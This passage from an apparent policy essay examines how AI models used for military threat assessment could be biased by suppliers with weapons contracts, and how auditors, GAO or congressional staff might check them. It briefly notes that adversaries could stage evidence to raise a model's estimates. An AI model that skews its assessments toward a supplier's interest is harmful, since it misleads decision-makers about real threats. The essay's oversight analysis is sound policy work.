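The company that supplies the model may have a financial interest in its answers. Thielmann's article for the Arms Control Association gives the example of firms that assess a foreign country's missile defences and could later win contracts to defeat them. A company that sold both threat-assessment software and interceptors would have the same conflict of interest.

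The larger contract can outweigh the smaller one. Suppose a company earns $5 million in profit from a system that estimates enemy missile numbers, and is also competing for a $2 billion interceptor contract with a 10 percent profit margin. If a more alarming estimate raised its chance of winning that contract by 10 percentage points, its expected profit would rise by $20 million, four times what it earns from the estimation system.

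Nobody has shown publicly that a company has tuned an AI system for this purpose, and a company that did so would risk its reputation with every other customer. But contractors have distorted other figures to make a sale. Enthoven told American Heritage that Lockheed won the contract for the C-5A transport plane with a bid far below what the plane cost to build. To deal with such figures, his office made its own cost estimates. Its estimates for the B-70 bomber and missile defence were considerably higher than the services'.

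The simplest remedy would be to bar a firm from selling weapons against any threat that its software assesses. This could exclude the firms that know most about the technology, since people who build missiles are often the best judges of other people's missiles. A less restrictive rule would let these firms compete, but require them to disclose the conflict of interest and have a supplier without one assess the same evidence.

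### Rules and bodies in late 2026

American analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which was written well before agencies began drafting with language models. It rules out advocacy and directs analysts to explain their sources, assumptions and uncertainty. These standards can apply to a machine's draft as well as a person's, but no public American rule appears to require an agency to keep tuning data, rejected versions and run logs for an outside checker. Congress did include a subtitle on artificial intelligence in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

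Britain has more detailed proposals. Hughes and colleagues interviewed analysts and officials in 2023 and early 2024 and ran an exercise in which senior officials had to respond to intelligence produced with AI. The officials trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes, and trusted it more when evidence from other sources agreed with it. The study recommends:

- standard terms for the uncertainty that AI adds, and a threshold for telling readers that an assessment used it
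- a plain main text, with technical detail for readers who ask for it
- short expert briefings just before decisions that depend heavily on AI
- formal accreditation of AI systems used in intelligence

These were recommendations, not rules. They would also leave each organization to test its own systems for particular tasks, under a procedure accredited by someone else. This is practical because the organization knows the work, but an organization with a stake in high estimates would still be testing its own model.

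The Pentagon body most like Enthoven's office in recent decades was the Office of Net Assessment, which compared American forces with those of adversaries. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff reassigned and its contracts cancelled on 13 March 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025) calls the office secretive and sometimes opaque, and reports that a spokesman suggested it would reopen in a new form. Hegseth restored it that October with a lower status and a smaller budget. Yet an official Department of Defense (2026) list of key positions, dated August, includes Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". The office may survive without its old directorship, but it is clearly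 weaker than it was.

The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office has also shrunk. It judges whether American weapons work and does not assess threats, but its cuts show what can happen to a checker inside the department it checks. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its authorized civilian positions cut from 126 to 30, with projected savings of $300 million a year. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that a year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that staffing had recovered only to 45 positions by September 2025. GAO also found that the number of programmes the office oversaw had fallen from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of those programmes had finished testing or ended, so the cuts do not explain the whole drop. The remaining staff told GAO they were covering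 weapons outside their expertise.

The cuts also reached outside experts. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research centre that supported the testing office, received a notice ending all of that work, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. Senator Warren's office complained in a 2026 letter that the department had not provided any analysis to justify the reorganization.

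Inspectors general can investigate from inside, as the Pentagon's did at Central Command. That inquiry looked mainly for falsification, but an AI system can produce inflated estimates even when nobody has falsified anything. To check such a system, an inspector general would need instructions to measure accuracy and technical staff who could rerun the model.

Congress can ask GAO to run the checks. For its audit of the testing office, GAO reviewed Hegseth's memo and interviewed staff. Classified systems are harder for legislators to examine, because few of their staff may know that a system exists. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Reportedly Created Secret Tech Sabotage Unit in April*, citing Politico, reports that only a limited number of congressional staff seem to have been briefed on a classified office for disrupting foreign weapons programmes. A Pentagon spokesman called the account "simply not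 true" and said that the department would give committees the information they need. A classified AI model that estimates threats could be just as hard to find as such an office.

### The case against outside checkers

Officials have a serious argument for secrecy. In 2026 the Pentagon's testing office put its published reports, some of them years old, behind a login that requires a department identity card. An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Publishing tests of a threat-assessment model may be riskier. An adversary who learned which evidence raises the model's estimates could stage that evidence, much as a few bombers circling over Moscow may have misled the attachés in 1955.

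This is a good reason not to publish the tests, but a weak reason to keep them from people with security clearances. Enthoven's analysts and the CIA's both worked with secret data. Cleared staff from GAO or a congressional committee could run the model on the agency's own computers and publish only a general finding.

The other practical objection is that the checks take time. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they know it unless they change how they work. Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI could breach British standards, which require analysts to cover the available evidence. They also cite an estimate that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year.

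An agency can audit a budget forecast before acting on it, but an officer facing an incoming attack can't wait for an audit. Even the missile estimate of February 1960 took months to write. Software can keep the logs automatically, and a checker can examine a sample of assessments afterwards. If AI does save each analyst 45 days a year, an agency could use 10 of those days for checking and still save 35.

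The hardest objection is that the people who run the checks can have political motives too. The sponsors of Team B called it a check on the CIA, and it produced estimates that were much too high. In 2025 the administration removed intelligence officials and accused them of politicization. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that the Office of Net Assessment was also closed partly for political reasons, and cites a Pentagon post that accused the office of joining in a "Russian collusion hoax".

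Neutral checkers may not exist, but checks on a model require less trust than checks on an office of people, because someone with opposing politics can repeat them. Two committee staffers from rival parties could each give the same saved version of a model the same evidence and see whether its threat estimate rises when the client is a missile command. They might still disagree about which evidence to use.
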